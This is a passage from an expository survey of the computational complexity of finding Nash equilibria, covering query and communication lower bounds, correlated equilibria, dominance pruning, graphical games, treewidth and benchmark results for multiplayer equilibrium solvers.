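The two-player result also concerns games with many actions, so it does not address growth in the number of players. For many-player games, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) reports that reaching some small fixed error is PPAD-hard even when each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a sharp threshold for two-action graphical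 games. Having each player choose an action by coin toss gives an error of 1/2, and reaching any fixed error below that is PPAD-hard.

### When payoffs are a black box

The case for intractability from PPAD-hardness depends on an unproved assumption, but lower bounds can be proved without one when an algorithm can learn a game's payoffs only by querying one strategy profile at a time. If each of the n players has two actions, 2^n queries reveal the whole game. Any algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with a small enough fixed error needs 2^(Ω(n)) queries, which means at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero once n is large.

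In 2010 Hart and Mansour proved an exponential lower bound on the number of bits that players must exchange to find an exact equilibrium. The bound is partly due to the length of the answer, because the exact equilibria of their games can take exponentially many bits to write down. Approximate equilibria have short descriptions, so the length of the answer wouldn't explain an exponential bound for them.

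Hart and Nisan's 2013 result covered approximate equilibria, but only for deterministic algorithms. In *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), Goldberg and Katzman gave a simpler proof for every error below 1/2. A deterministic algorithm that makes too few queries cannot distinguish the games they describe from separate rounds of matching pennies between pairs of players, although the two have very different equilibria.

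The question remained open for randomised algorithms until *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2018; first circulated in 2013) proved a 2^(Ω(n)) lower bound that covers them. The bound applies to *well-supported* approximate equilibria, in which every action a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best. In an ordinary approximate equilibrium, a player can occasionally use a terrible action, as long as the average loss is at most ε.

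This difference matters when there are many players. If sixty players each make a serious mistake 1% of the time, at least one does so in 45% of games, which can change everyone else's payoffs. Babichenko could therefore extend the bound to ordinary approximate equilibria only when the error was about 1/n or smaller.

*Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) removed this restriction by replacing each player with a group that votes. The group's majority action counts as the original player's action, so occasional mistakes by its members rarely affect anyone else. For sixty players with two actions each and an error of 0.01, the paper's formula gives groups of 72, for a total of 4,320 players. Group size grows with the logarithm of n, which weakens the lower bound to 2^(Ω(n/log n)).

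Rubinstein restored the full 2^(Ω(n)) lower bound in 2016 without using groups. It holds even if a small fixed fraction of the players are allowed to gain more than ε by switching strategies.

The constants in these proofs make the bounds weak for games with few players. For two actions, Babichenko proves a lower bound of 2^(n/22170) queries for an error of one in 14 million. With sixty players, that is barely more than one query, and the bound reaches a billion only at about 665,000 players. With 3,609 actions per player, the exponent improves to n/6, apart from smaller factors. The theorems show that the cost grows exponentially, but not that a search among sixty players requires anything like 2^60 queries.

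### The hidden path

The lower bound starts from the path-following task that defines PPAD, but with the path hidden. Its vertices are corners of a hypercube, and querying a corner reveals only whether the path visits it and, if so, the previous and next corners. An algorithm can follow the path from its known end, but the path is exponentially long. It can also query corners elsewhere, but finding one in the middle of the path doesn't show how far away the other end is.

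Roughgarden gives a simple version of the counting argument, in which the path visits all N = 2^n vertices. Each request reveals at most three vertices: the one asked about and its two neighbours on the path. After N/10 requests, at least 70% of the vertices are still unseen, and any of these could be the end. Choosing the path at random gives a similar bound for randomised algorithms.

Babichenko turns the path into a game in two stages. He first uses a construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis to turn the path into a continuous map f from an n-dimensional cube to itself. The map moves points near the path along it, and moves all points far from the path in one default direction. It leaves a point almost in place only near the hidden end. Computing f at a point requires knowing only the part of the path close to that point.

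The second stage, based on a blog post by Eran Shmaya, uses two groups of n players. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1 from an evenly spaced list. If the first group picks a = (a1, …, an) and the second picks b = (b1, …, bn), the payoffs for player i in each group are

first group: −(ai − bi)^2

second group: −(bi − fi(a))^2

where fi(a) is the i-th coordinate of f(a). The first group wants to match the second, and the second wants to match what f does to the first group's choice. Both are satisfied only if a, b and f(a) nearly agree, so a is close to a fixed point and hence to the hidden end.

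Randomising doesn't let the players avoid the problem. A first-group player's average loss is the squared distance from ai to the average of bi, plus the variance of bi, which the player can't affect. So the player's best choice is the number on the list nearest to the average of bi. In a well-supported equilibrium with a small enough error, the player uses only the two nearest numbers.

Answering one payoff query in this game requires evaluating f at one point, which takes only a few requests about the path. An algorithm that found an equilibrium with few payoff queries would therefore also find the hidden end with few requests, which is impossible. To reduce the number of actions per player to two, Babichenko replaces each player with thousands of two-action players, each pointing up or down the list, which is why the exponent shrinks so much.

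In the older construction, consecutive corners on the path differ in a single coordinate, so a point can be almost fixed in all but a few coordinates without being near the end. Rubinstein replaces the corners with codewords from an error-correcting code, which differ from one another in a constant fraction of their coordinates. Away from the end, f then moves many coordinates at once, so a point that is nearly fixed in most coordinates must be close to the end. The bound therefore holds even if some players fail to best-reply.

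### Why faster algorithms for satisfiability make no difference

Like the bound of 2^n queries for pure equilibria, this lower bound limits the number of queries, not the amount of computation. An algorithm that could solve any 3-SAT formula instantly would still need to query a profile to obtain its payoff. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis therefore leaves the bound unchanged, as would a proof that P equals NP.

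More powerful queries can help, but only if the answers are unrealistically exact. Suppose every payoff is 0 or 1, and an algorithm can ask for the exact average payoff under any probability distribution over profiles. It can number the profiles 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give profile j a probability proportional to 2^j. The binary digits of the answer then list every payoff in the game, so a single query is enough. If answers are accurate only to within a fixed error, the algorithm can replace each query by sampling pure profiles, and Babichenko shows that the exponential bound still holds.

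The bound also depends on the payoffs having no known short description. At most 2^k games have a description of exactly k bits, so k answers that each ruled out half the candidates would identify the game. Goldberg and Roth proved that a number of queries polynomial in the length of the description is enough to find an approximate equilibrium, although their algorithm takes exponential computing time. For games with short descriptions, the difficulty is computational, and a proof that P equals NP would help.

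### When players know their own payoffs

An algorithm that must query every payoff it uses is at a disadvantage compared with real players, who may already know their own payoffs at every profile. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) divide the players of a two-action game into two groups, each of which knows all its members' payoffs. They prove that the groups must still exchange 2^(Ω(n)) bits to find an approximate equilibrium with some small fixed error, even if they may randomise and a small fraction of players may fail to best-reply.

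Their proof splits the description of the hidden path between the two camps. For each piece of information about a vertex, one camp holds a long list of bits and the other knows which bit to read, so neither can follow the path alone. A *simulation theorem*, which converts lower bounds on queries into lower bounds on communication, shows that no exchange of messages does much better than querying the vertices one at a time. The game's payoffs then reward the camps for combining what they know and finding a fixed point.

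Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less communication than finding one. Once the players have seen a short description of it, each can work out privately whether they would gain by switching strategies and report the answer in a single bit.

The communication bound also limits how fast players can learn by repeating a game. In an *uncoupled* learning process, each player adjusts using only their own payoffs and what the others have done so far. Players communicate only through their actions, so any such process needs exponentially many rounds to reach an approximate equilibrium in some games. Babichenko and Rubinstein quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." The theorem supports this claim for the hardest games, but not for easy ones such as the entry game.

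### Correlated equilibrium

The search becomes much easier if players can follow a shared signal. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced, a mediator draws a profile from a publicly known probability distribution and privately tells each player their own part. No player can gain by disobeying, given what they have been told. A traffic light works this way, because a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red. A coarse correlated equilibrium is less demanding, because players must decide whether to obey before hearing their instructions.

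In the entry game, the mediator could pick one of the three profiles with two entrants, each with probability 1/3. A firm told to enter knows that exactly one rival will enter, so obeying earns 1 instead of 0. A firm told to stay out knows that both rivals will enter, so it would lose 1 by entering. Each firm earns 2/3 on average, compared with 0 when all three randomise independently.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the profiles. For three firms there are eight probabilities and six conditions, one for each instruction that each firm might receive. Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so the probability of each profile is the product of the players' individual probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

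Listing all 2^n probabilities would still take exponential time, but simple learning rules avoid listing them. In *regret matching*, each player tracks their *regret* for not having switched from action x to action y, which is how much more they would have earned by playing y every time they played x. A player who has just played x switches to y with a probability proportional to that regret if it is positive, and repeats x with the remaining probability. As play continues, everyone's average regret approaches zero.

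After T rounds, the mediator picks one of the T profiles the players used, each with probability 1/T. A player's gain from switching to y whenever told to play x equals their average regret, so if the regrets are small, this distribution is an approximate correlated equilibrium. With sixty players and two actions each, a round needs 61 queries, one for the current profile and one for each player's possible switch. The number of rounds needed for a given error is polynomial in the number of players, so the total number of queries is too.

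Babichenko calls this result surprising because the algorithm queries only a tiny fraction of the payoffs. It can still confirm its answer because the distribution uses only profiles the players have visited, and the algorithm has already queried the payoff of every switch away from them.

The same method doesn't find a Nash equilibrium. Suppose play in the entry game has rotated among the three profiles with two entrants, so that each firm has entered two-thirds of the time. If each firm now enters independently with probability 2/3, they will sometimes play profiles that never occurred in the rotation. Entering then earns 3 − 4 × 2/3 = 1/3 on average and staying out earns 0, so every firm would gain by always entering. In two-player zero-sum games, however, Roughgarden shows that the players' separate averages quickly approach a Nash equilibrium.

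In the query model, a randomised algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium with few queries if a small error is allowed. As Chen and colleagues explain, exponentially many queries are necessary if the algorithm is deterministic or the equilibrium must be exact. If an algorithm can also obtain exact expected payoffs at mixed profiles, as in games with the polynomial expectation property, it can compute an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time without randomising.

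### Guarantees when the whole payoff table is given

When the input is a full payoff table, an algorithm can read all of it in time polynomial in the table's length. The question is then how small an error the algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed but each may have many actions. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026) report in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* that the best guarantee for two players is about 0.309. For three players it is just above 1/2, achieved by an algorithm that researchers found with the help of a large language model.

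For more players, the standard method adds one player at a time. Suppose an algorithm guarantees error α for r players. The method fixes any action s for a new player, runs the algorithm on the resulting game among the other r players, and finds the new player's best reply b to the strategies it returns. The new player then plays s with probability t = 1/(2 − α) and b otherwise. The others can each gain at most α when the new player plays s and at most 1 when the new player plays b, so their average gain is at most tα + (1 − t), which equals t. The new player loses at most 1 by playing s and nothing by playing b, for an average loss of at most t. The method therefore guarantees error t for r + 1 players.

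A single player can play an exact best reply, so the error is 0 for one player, 1/2 for two, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four, and 1 − 1/m for m players in general. Starting from a better algorithm for a few players helps only slightly. For example, starting from the three-player algorithm improves the guarantee for 100 players from 0.99 to about 0.9899.

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues presented an algorithm that guarantees an error of 1 − s/m for any fixed s below about 1.587, if m is large enough. For 100 players and s = 1.58, the formula gives 0.9842, although the proof may require more players. The algorithm repeatedly solves a linear program to find a small change in everyone's strategies that lowers the largest gain available to any player. When no such change exists, the linear program identifies the players and switches that prevent one. The algorithm uses this information and a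 record of earlier repairs to move to a new profile and continue.

The improvement matters mainly for theory. A table for 100 players has at least 2^100 rows, too many to write down. Also, when each player has *a* actions, randomising evenly over them guarantees an error of 1 − 1/*a* without any computation, so the new algorithm gives a better guarantee only when *a* exceeds about *m*/1.587.

A result that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026 suggests that polynomial-time algorithms can't avoid an error guarantee that approaches 1 as players are added. It relies on *PPAD-ETH*, the assumption that finding the end of a path takes time 2^(Ω(n)), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the length of the circuits' description. If this assumption is true, then for every fixed error below 1 there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee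 that error.

PPAD-ETH resembles the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the new algorithms for 3-SAT don't contradict PPAD-ETH, because it allows for the logarithmic factors they save in the exponent. Rubinstein supports the assumption mainly by pointing to lower bounds of this size proved for algorithms that treat the circuits as black boxes. An algorithm that examined how the circuits work might still be faster.

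Deng and colleagues start from Rubinstein's theorem on two-player games with N actions each. If PPAD-ETH holds, finding an equilibrium to within some small fixed error takes about N^(log N) steps, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. This nearly matches the running time of an older algorithm, which tries every strategy that randomises evenly over a short list of actions. Deng and colleagues turn such a game into one with more players, in which even a very large error is hard to reach.

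In the new game, each player submits a sequence of profiles of the original game. A filter then runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, it scores the submitted profiles by how well their actions do against the actions in the other submissions, then reduces the total weight of all sequences by a fixed proportion, starting with those that score lowest. A player earns 1 if their sequence keeps its full weight to the end and 0 otherwise. After enough rounds, the average payoff must be close to 0.

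If the submissions in some round come close to an equilibrium of the original game, a simple calculation recovers it. If they never do, every round has high-scoring profiles available, and a player who submitted those would almost certainly earn 1. Nearly every player could then gain almost 1 by switching, so their strategies in the new game would not form an approximate equilibrium, even with an allowed error of 0.99. Any approximate equilibrium of the new game therefore yields one of the original game. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol helped find and simplify the proof.

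The number of players needed for this hardness depends on the error. An error of 0.99 can't be hard to reach with 100 players or fewer, because a method that adds players one at a time guarantees that error. Deng and colleagues' construction needs more than this minimum, and they leave open how far the number can be reduced.

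## Discarding profiles when players move at the same time

A search for equilibria can skip any profile ruled out in advance. The simplest way to rule out profiles is to look for actions that a player would never choose.

### Removing dominated actions

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It *weakly dominates* another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. No equilibrium, pure or mixed, uses a strictly dominated action, because the player would gain by switching to the action that dominates it. In a 30-player game with two actions each, discarding a strictly dominated action for ten of the players leaves each of them one action and cuts the number of profiles from 2^30, about a billion, to 2^20, about a million.

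Removing one action can make another dominated, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. Suppose that in the three-firm entry game, firm 1 receives a subsidy of 3 for entering and firm 3 pays an extra cost of 2. Firm 1 now earns 6, 4 or 2 by entering, depending on how many rivals enter, so entering strictly dominates staying out. Firm 3 would earn 1 as the only entrant, so at first neither of its actions is dominated. Once we know that firm 1 will enter, firm 3 can earn only −1 or −3 by entering, so it stays out. Firm 2 then earns 1 by entering, so it enters too. The number of profiles falls from eight to four, then two, then one. With strict dominance, the order of removal does not affect the result.

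Testing for dominance can be as slow as the search it is meant to shorten. If an algorithm can learn payoffs only by querying profiles, it must compare two actions under all 2^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions, because the preference could reverse in any combination it skips. For one player out of 30, that is about 537 million comparisons. Testing all 30 players takes 30 × 2^29 comparisons, the same number as checking the whole payoff table for pure equilibria. Removing dominated actions from an unstructured table therefore doesn't make it faster to find a pure equilibrium, though it can still shrink the game before a search for mixed ones.

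A short payoff rule doesn't always make the dominance test easier. Suppose action A gives a payoff of 0 if the other players' choices satisfy a logical formula and 1 if they don't, while action B always gives 1/2. A strictly dominates B exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so the test is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. The test is trivial in the entry game because more rivals always mean a lower payoff from entering, so if entering is profitable when everyone else enters, it is always profitable.

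Also removing weakly dominated actions can lose equilibria. Suppose two drivers on a narrow road can each be careful or careless. Both lose 1 if both are careless, and otherwise both get 0. Being careful weakly dominates being careless, yet the game has three pure equilibria, and in two of them one driver is careless. If we remove the first driver's careless action, the second driver becomes indifferent and both of their actions survive. If we start with the second driver instead, both of the first driver's actions survive, so the remaining equilibria depend on the order of removal.

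Removing weakly dominated actions can eliminate a game's only pure equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails while player 3 picks red or blue. The first two play matching pennies if player 3 picks blue, but if player 3 picks red, each of them earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Player 3 earns 1 for picking blue when both others show tails, and 0 otherwise. Blue weakly dominates red, but the only pure equilibrium is heads, heads, red. Removing red leaves only matching pennies, so a search of the smaller game would find no pure equilibrium even though the original game has one. At least one mixed equilibrium always survives, and every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original.

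### Building a profile one player at a time

*Backtracking* searches the remaining profiles by choosing an action for player 1, then for player 2, and so on. If the actions chosen so far rule out a best reply by some player, it discards every profile that contains them and returns to the last choice it can change.

In the sixty-firm entry game, backtracking can discard a partial profile as soon as a third firm enters. Each of the three will lose at least 1 whatever the other firms do, so each would gain by staying out. The search then visits 72,101 partial profiles, including the ones it rejects, in a tree with more than 2 × 10^18 nodes.

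This works because, under the payoff rule, further entry can only make things worse. Without such a rule, an algorithm can judge a player's action only by checking every combination of choices the unassigned players might make. With r players unassigned, that takes 2^r comparisons, as many as there are profiles to skip, so backtracking saves almost nothing when a payoff can depend arbitrarily on everyone's actions. Backtracking works well when each payoff depends on only a few other players, because an action can be judged once those players' actions are assigned.

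Suppose fifty firms stand around a lake and each competes only with the firms on either side. Entering earns a firm 3, 1 or −1 if none, one or both of its neighbours enter, and staying out earns 0. A firm should therefore stay out only if both neighbours enter. Once firms 1, 2 and 3 have chosen, we can check firm 2, which rules out four of the eight combinations. After that, each additional firm multiplies the number of surviving partial profiles by about 1.32 on average instead of 2.

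The game also takes far fewer numbers to write down. Each firm's payoff depends on three firms' actions, so it takes eight numbers to describe, and the whole game takes 400. A full payoff table would need 50 × 2^50, or about 5.6 × 10^16. This is a graphical game, with the ring of firms as its network. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013; first presented in 2001) introduced such games, with examples such as salespeople who compete with those in neighbouring regions. If each of n players has m actions and at most d neighbours, the description needs at most n × m^(d+1) payoffs instead of n × m^n.

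### Working along a line or a tree

Even in a graphical game, backtracking can repeat the same work many times. Suppose 50 players with two actions each stand in a line, the last two play matching pennies, and the other 48 always earn 0. The game has no pure equilibrium, but backtracking from the front reaches the same dead end separately for each of the 2^48 combinations of the first 48 players' actions.

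*Dynamic programming* avoids the repetition by storing only the information needed to check later players. Suppose the lakeside firms are now arranged in a line. Among the firms whose actions are already set, only the last two affect the rest of the search. The method moves along the line and, for each pair of actions these two can take, counts the ways to set the earlier firms' actions so that every firm checked so far is best-replying. The firms at the two ends have only one neighbour, so they always enter. For five firms, the counts are as follows.

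| Latest two firms | Out, out | Out, in | In, out | In, in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For example, "in, out" for firms 4 and 5 can follow "out, in" or "in, in" for firms 3 and 4, because firm 4 is right to enter as long as its neighbours don't both enter. Its count is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. Firm 5 must enter, so only the "out, in" and "in, in" columns of the last row count, and they add up to two equilibria. Tracing back through the table shows that these are 10101 and 11011.

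For a line of fifty firms, the method makes 392 checks and counts 696,081 pure equilibria. For the ring around the lake, it runs once for each of the four combinations of choices by firms 1 and 2 and checks that the two ends fit together. It counts 1,276,942 equilibria among 10^15 profiles. Listing all the equilibria would take longer, but the tables are enough to produce any one of them.

The same idea works on a tree. Kearns and colleagues choose one player as the root and start from the outermost players. Each player passes the next player towards the root a table showing, for each combination of their two actions, whether everyone further out can be best-replying. A player who receives such tables from k neighbours tries every combination of actions for those neighbours, itself and the next player inwards. With two actions each, there are 2^(k+2) combinations, as many as there are entries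 in the player's own payoff table. The total work is therefore proportional to the length of the game's description. The root then picks an action that works and tells its neighbours which actions to play, and they do the same for the players further out.

If the network isn't a tree, merging players can turn it into one. For example, we can fold the ring of 50 firms into a line of 25 pairs, each with four joint actions. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest merged group.

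### Treewidth and its limits

*Treewidth* measures how large such groups have to be. To calculate it, we cover the network with overlapping groups of players and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two linked players must share a group, and the groups that contain a given player must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring 2 and a 100 × 100 grid 100. If all n players are linked to one another, the treewidth is n − 1.

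The running time depends on the number of neighbours as well as the treewidth, because an algorithm can evaluate a player's action only after fixing the actions of all that player's neighbours. The standard algorithm therefore stores the actions of every player in a group and of all their neighbours. If each player has m actions and at most d neighbours, and the treewidth is w, the running time is m^((d+1)w) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the game's description.

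In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm that seemed to remove d from this exponent, and other researchers accepted it as the best available. Lampis and Lu (2026) showed in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* that the algorithm is flawed and that no algorithm is likely to remove d from the exponent.

The argument uses the problem of finding k mutual friends in a social network. It divides the network into k parts of N people each and looks for one person from each part. For each part, a group of about log2 N players, with two actions each, encodes the chosen person's number in binary. For every two parts, a checking player sees both numbers and tests whether the two people are friends. If they aren't, two more players play matching pennies. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when k such friends exist.

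The treewidth of this game is at most 3k^2 however many people are in the network, but each checker has about 2 log2 N neighbours. If the running time depended exponentially on treewidth alone, the exponential part of the time to find k mutual friends would depend only on k. Complexity theorists think such an algorithm is about as unlikely as a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

Lampis and Lu found a way to reduce the exponent. Suppose the groups are arranged in a line. At any point along it, at most half of a player's neighbours have already appeared, or at most half are still to come. The algorithm can store the actions of the neighbours that have appeared until it reaches half of them, then guess the actions of the rest and store those guesses instead. It therefore stores actions for at most about half of a player's neighbours at a time. In a branching tree, a player's neighbours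 may be split evenly among three branches, so the saving is only about a third.

With two actions, six neighbours per player and width 5, the exponential factor falls from 2^35, about 34 billion, to 2^25, about 34 million. If the groups can be arranged in a line, it falls to 2^20, about a million. Lampis and Lu show that a better exponent for lines would refute pw-SETH, a conjecture about satisfiability. They leave open whether the saving for trees could be a half instead of a third. The recent 3-SAT algorithms don't contradict pw-SETH by themselves, because their running time depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the width.

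Sparse networks can have large treewidth, and deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists remains NP-complete even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. A player whose action affects nobody else can best-reply at the end, so we can remove such players repeatedly until none are left. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Jiang, 2010) shows that a family of networks allows a polynomial-time search exactly when the networks that remain have bounded treewidth. This result holds under standard complexity assumptions when a fixed number of others affect each payoff.

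### Polymatrix and action-graph games

A payoff that depends on every player's action can still have structure that a search can use. In a polymatrix game, for example, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in two-player games with each of the others. With fifty players and two actions each, specifying the game takes four payoffs for each of the 50 × 49 ordered pairs of players, or 9,800 numbers in total.

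Dominance is easy to test in these games. To find the worst case for one action compared with another, we can pick each opponent's least favourable action separately and add up the payoff differences. With fifty players and two actions each, this takes 98 look-ups instead of 2^49 comparisons. Backtracking can use the same calculation for the players it hasn't yet assigned. The entry game is of this type because each rival that enters lowers an entrant's payoff by 2. This is why a third entrant was enough to reject a partial profile.

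*Action-graph games* use a network that links actions instead of players. A payoff depends on the player's own action and on how many players chose each neighbouring action. Suppose sixty firms each open a shop in one of ten towns around a lake, and a shop's earnings depend only on the number of shops in its own town and the two adjacent towns. There are 37,820 combinations of these three numbers for the 59 rivals, so describing the game takes 378,200 payoffs for the ten towns, compared with 60 × 10^60 in the full table. The saving comes from counting the firms in each town without recording which firms they are, and this also helps in games with no network.

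### Approximate equilibria on networks

Mixed strategies are harder on a network, because a table indexed by two players' probabilities has infinitely many entries. Kearns and colleagues restrict each probability to an evenly spaced grid and look for approximate best replies. The spacing depends on the size of a player's neighbourhood but not on the total number of players. If each neighbourhood has three players, including the player at its centre, and the allowed error is 0.05, their formula requires steps of about 1/3,000, which gives tables with about nine million entries. For neighbourhoods of ten, it requires steps of about 1/2,700,000. A coarser grid may be enough in practice, and they illustrate the method on an eight-player game with steps of 0.01.

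Finding an exact mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard even on networks that are nearly lines, with groups of at most three players. Pure equilibria are easy to find on these networks if each player has few neighbours. On general networks, even rough approximations are hard to find. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that the threshold for two-action graphical games is an error of 1/2, below which finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

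They also found the exact threshold for well-supported equilibria, in which players may use only actions that are nearly best. If at most d others affect each payoff, with d at least 2, a simple algorithm guarantees an error of

ε = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1),

and doing better is PPAD-complete. The threshold is 0.6 for two neighbours, about 0.78 for three and 0.998 for ten.

The algorithm relaxes dominance. It looks for a player with an action that is within ε of the best whatever the neighbours do, which takes at most 2^d comparisons per player. It fixes that player's action, simplifies the game and repeats. When no such action is left, each remaining player chooses between their two actions with equal probability. For each of these players, some combination of the neighbours' actions makes the first action better by more than ε, and another makes the second better by more than ε. These differences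 partly cancel, which keeps the average difference between the two actions within ε.

In the hardness proof, players act as logic gates. For example, a player representing a NOT gate earns 1 for doing the opposite of its input player, and 0 otherwise. One type of gate copies a definite input to two outputs. If the input player randomises, the gate must still give at least one definite output. More neighbours make this gate's output more reliable, which is why the threshold rises with d.

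Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could also reach an error of 1/2 when players have more than two actions. If PPAD-ETH is true, the October 2026 result by Deng and colleagues rules this out. The hard games in that result have a fixed number of players, so each is a graphical game in which every player is linked to all the others.

Better approximations are possible in polymatrix games. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives an algorithm with an error of 0.191 when each player has two actions, slightly better than the previous 0.2. Reaching an error below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard, and nobody knows how hard the problem is for errors between about 0.088 and 0.191.

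### Guessing which actions players use

Someone who needs a nearly exact mixed equilibrium can use *support enumeration*, the method that found the entry game's seven equilibria. It tries a *support* for each player, the set of actions they play with positive probability, then solves for the probabilities and checks that no other action would earn more. A player with m actions has 2^m − 1 possible supports, so n players have (2^m − 1)^n combinations. Three players with five actions each have 29,791 combinations. Six players with six actions each have about 63 billion, although their game has only 46,656 pure profiles.

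The work for each guess depends on the number of players. McKelvey and McLennan (1996), in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, explain that the equations are linear for two players but in general are polynomials of degree n − 1 for n players. Suppose three firms each earn 1 by entering if at most one rival enters, lose 1 if both do, and get 0 by staying out. If a firm's rivals enter with probabilities q and r, entering earns it 1 − 2qr on average. A firm randomises only if this average is 0, so if all three randomise, the product of any two firms' entry probabilities must be 1/2, and each firm enters with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71.

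Dominance and backtracking can reduce the number of guesses. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham's version starts with small supports and assigns them one player at a time. It drops a partial guess if one of the chosen actions is dominated, given the supports that the other players may still use. In the original entry game, for example, if a partial guess has firms 2 and 3 always entering, staying out strictly dominates entering for firm 1, so the search can skip every completion of that guess in which firm 1 enters with positive probability.

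Games with random payoffs often have an equilibrium with small supports, and large two-player ones usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. A solver that tries small supports first can therefore do well on random games and still be slow on harder ones.

### Excluding regions of strategy space

Another approach divides the space of mixed strategies into regions and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium. *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games* (Berg and Sandholm, 2017) uses boxes as regions, with one dimension for each probability that the players can choose freely. If n players have m actions each, there are (m − 1) × n such probabilities.

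The algorithm takes the profile at the centre of a box and calculates the most that any player could gain by switching strategy. This gain is zero at an equilibrium, and there is a limit to how fast it can change as the probabilities change. If the gain at the centre is large enough compared with the size of the box, it can't fall to zero anywhere inside, so the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its longest side. It always continues with the box that looks most promising, wherever that is, so it can't get stuck near a profile that is only better than its neighbours.

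In the three-firm entry game, the first box is a cube that contains all possible combinations of entry probabilities. At its centre, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and earns 0.5 on average, but could earn 1 by always entering, a gain of 0.5. Berg and Sandholm bound the gain's rate of change by twice the range of payoffs. The bound is 8 here, so there is no equilibrium within 0.5/8 = 0.0625 of the centre. The corners of the cube are about 0.87 away, so the algorithm has to split the cube. At the corner where nobody enters, the gain is 3, so there is no equilibrium within 3/8 = 0.375 of that corner.

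The method is guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium for any error above zero. With a fixed error and number of actions, the proven bound on its running time is exponential in the number of players. For three players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.001, the bound is about 69 billion steps, but the search usually takes far fewer in practice. The table shows the paper's results for 1,000 random games of each size, run on a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes per game.

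| Players | Actions each | Payoffs in the table | Average time (seconds) | Games that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 81 | 26 | 1% |
| 3 | 5 | 375 | 900 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 99 | 8% |
| 4 | 3 | 324 | 352 | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 125 | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 1,215 | 520 | 46% |

The exclusion method failed on every three-player game with five actions per player, although a computer can check such a game for pure equilibria almost instantly. The difficulty comes from the twelve continuous probabilities, not the size of the payoff table. Structured games could take even longer, and random graphical games with three players and three actions each took nearly ten hours on average when there was no time limit. Berg and Sandholm also tested six algorithms in the software package Gambit. Most usually finished in under a second, but each failed on some games.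 The researchers suggest running one of these algorithms first and switching to the exclusion method if it fails.

Newer solvers have raised these limits. The solver in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) also divides strategy space into regions, but starts by finding a good approximate equilibrium. For every action, it multiplies the action's probability by how far its payoff falls below the player's best payoff. All these products are zero at an equilibrium, so the largest one measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. For each region, a simpler linear problem gives a lower bound on this measure. The solver discards the region if that bound is higher than the value for the best profile found so far. If stopped early, it returns that profile and an upper bound on how much any player could gain by switching strategies.

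Černý and colleagues tested the method on 96 random graphical games with up to six players and six actions each. It solved all of them within the one-hour limit, while two earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee ran out of time on 77 and 76 of them. The largest of these games has 279,936 payoffs. They report that the method still can't solve much larger games, mainly because the payoff table becomes too big to construct.

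They chose these games because the usual tests were too easy. In four other classes from GAMUT, a widely used generator of test games, checking every pure profile nearly always found an equilibrium, or something very close to one, in under two seconds. Fast times on such games are weak evidence of how well a solver handles games whose only equilibria are mixed.

Exact solvers can still fail suddenly as a game grows. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports results for three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with one card per player and a single round of betting. An exact method solved the game with a four-card deck in 1.1 seconds but couldn't solve it with five cards in eight hours, although the extra card only raises the number of action sequences per player from 32 to 40. Ganzfried's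 own method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. It repeatedly adjusts all the players' strategies to reduce the total they could gain by switching strategies. After 20,000 adjustments on the five-card game, no player could gain more than 0.0016 per hand on average.

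## Pruning the tree when players move in turn

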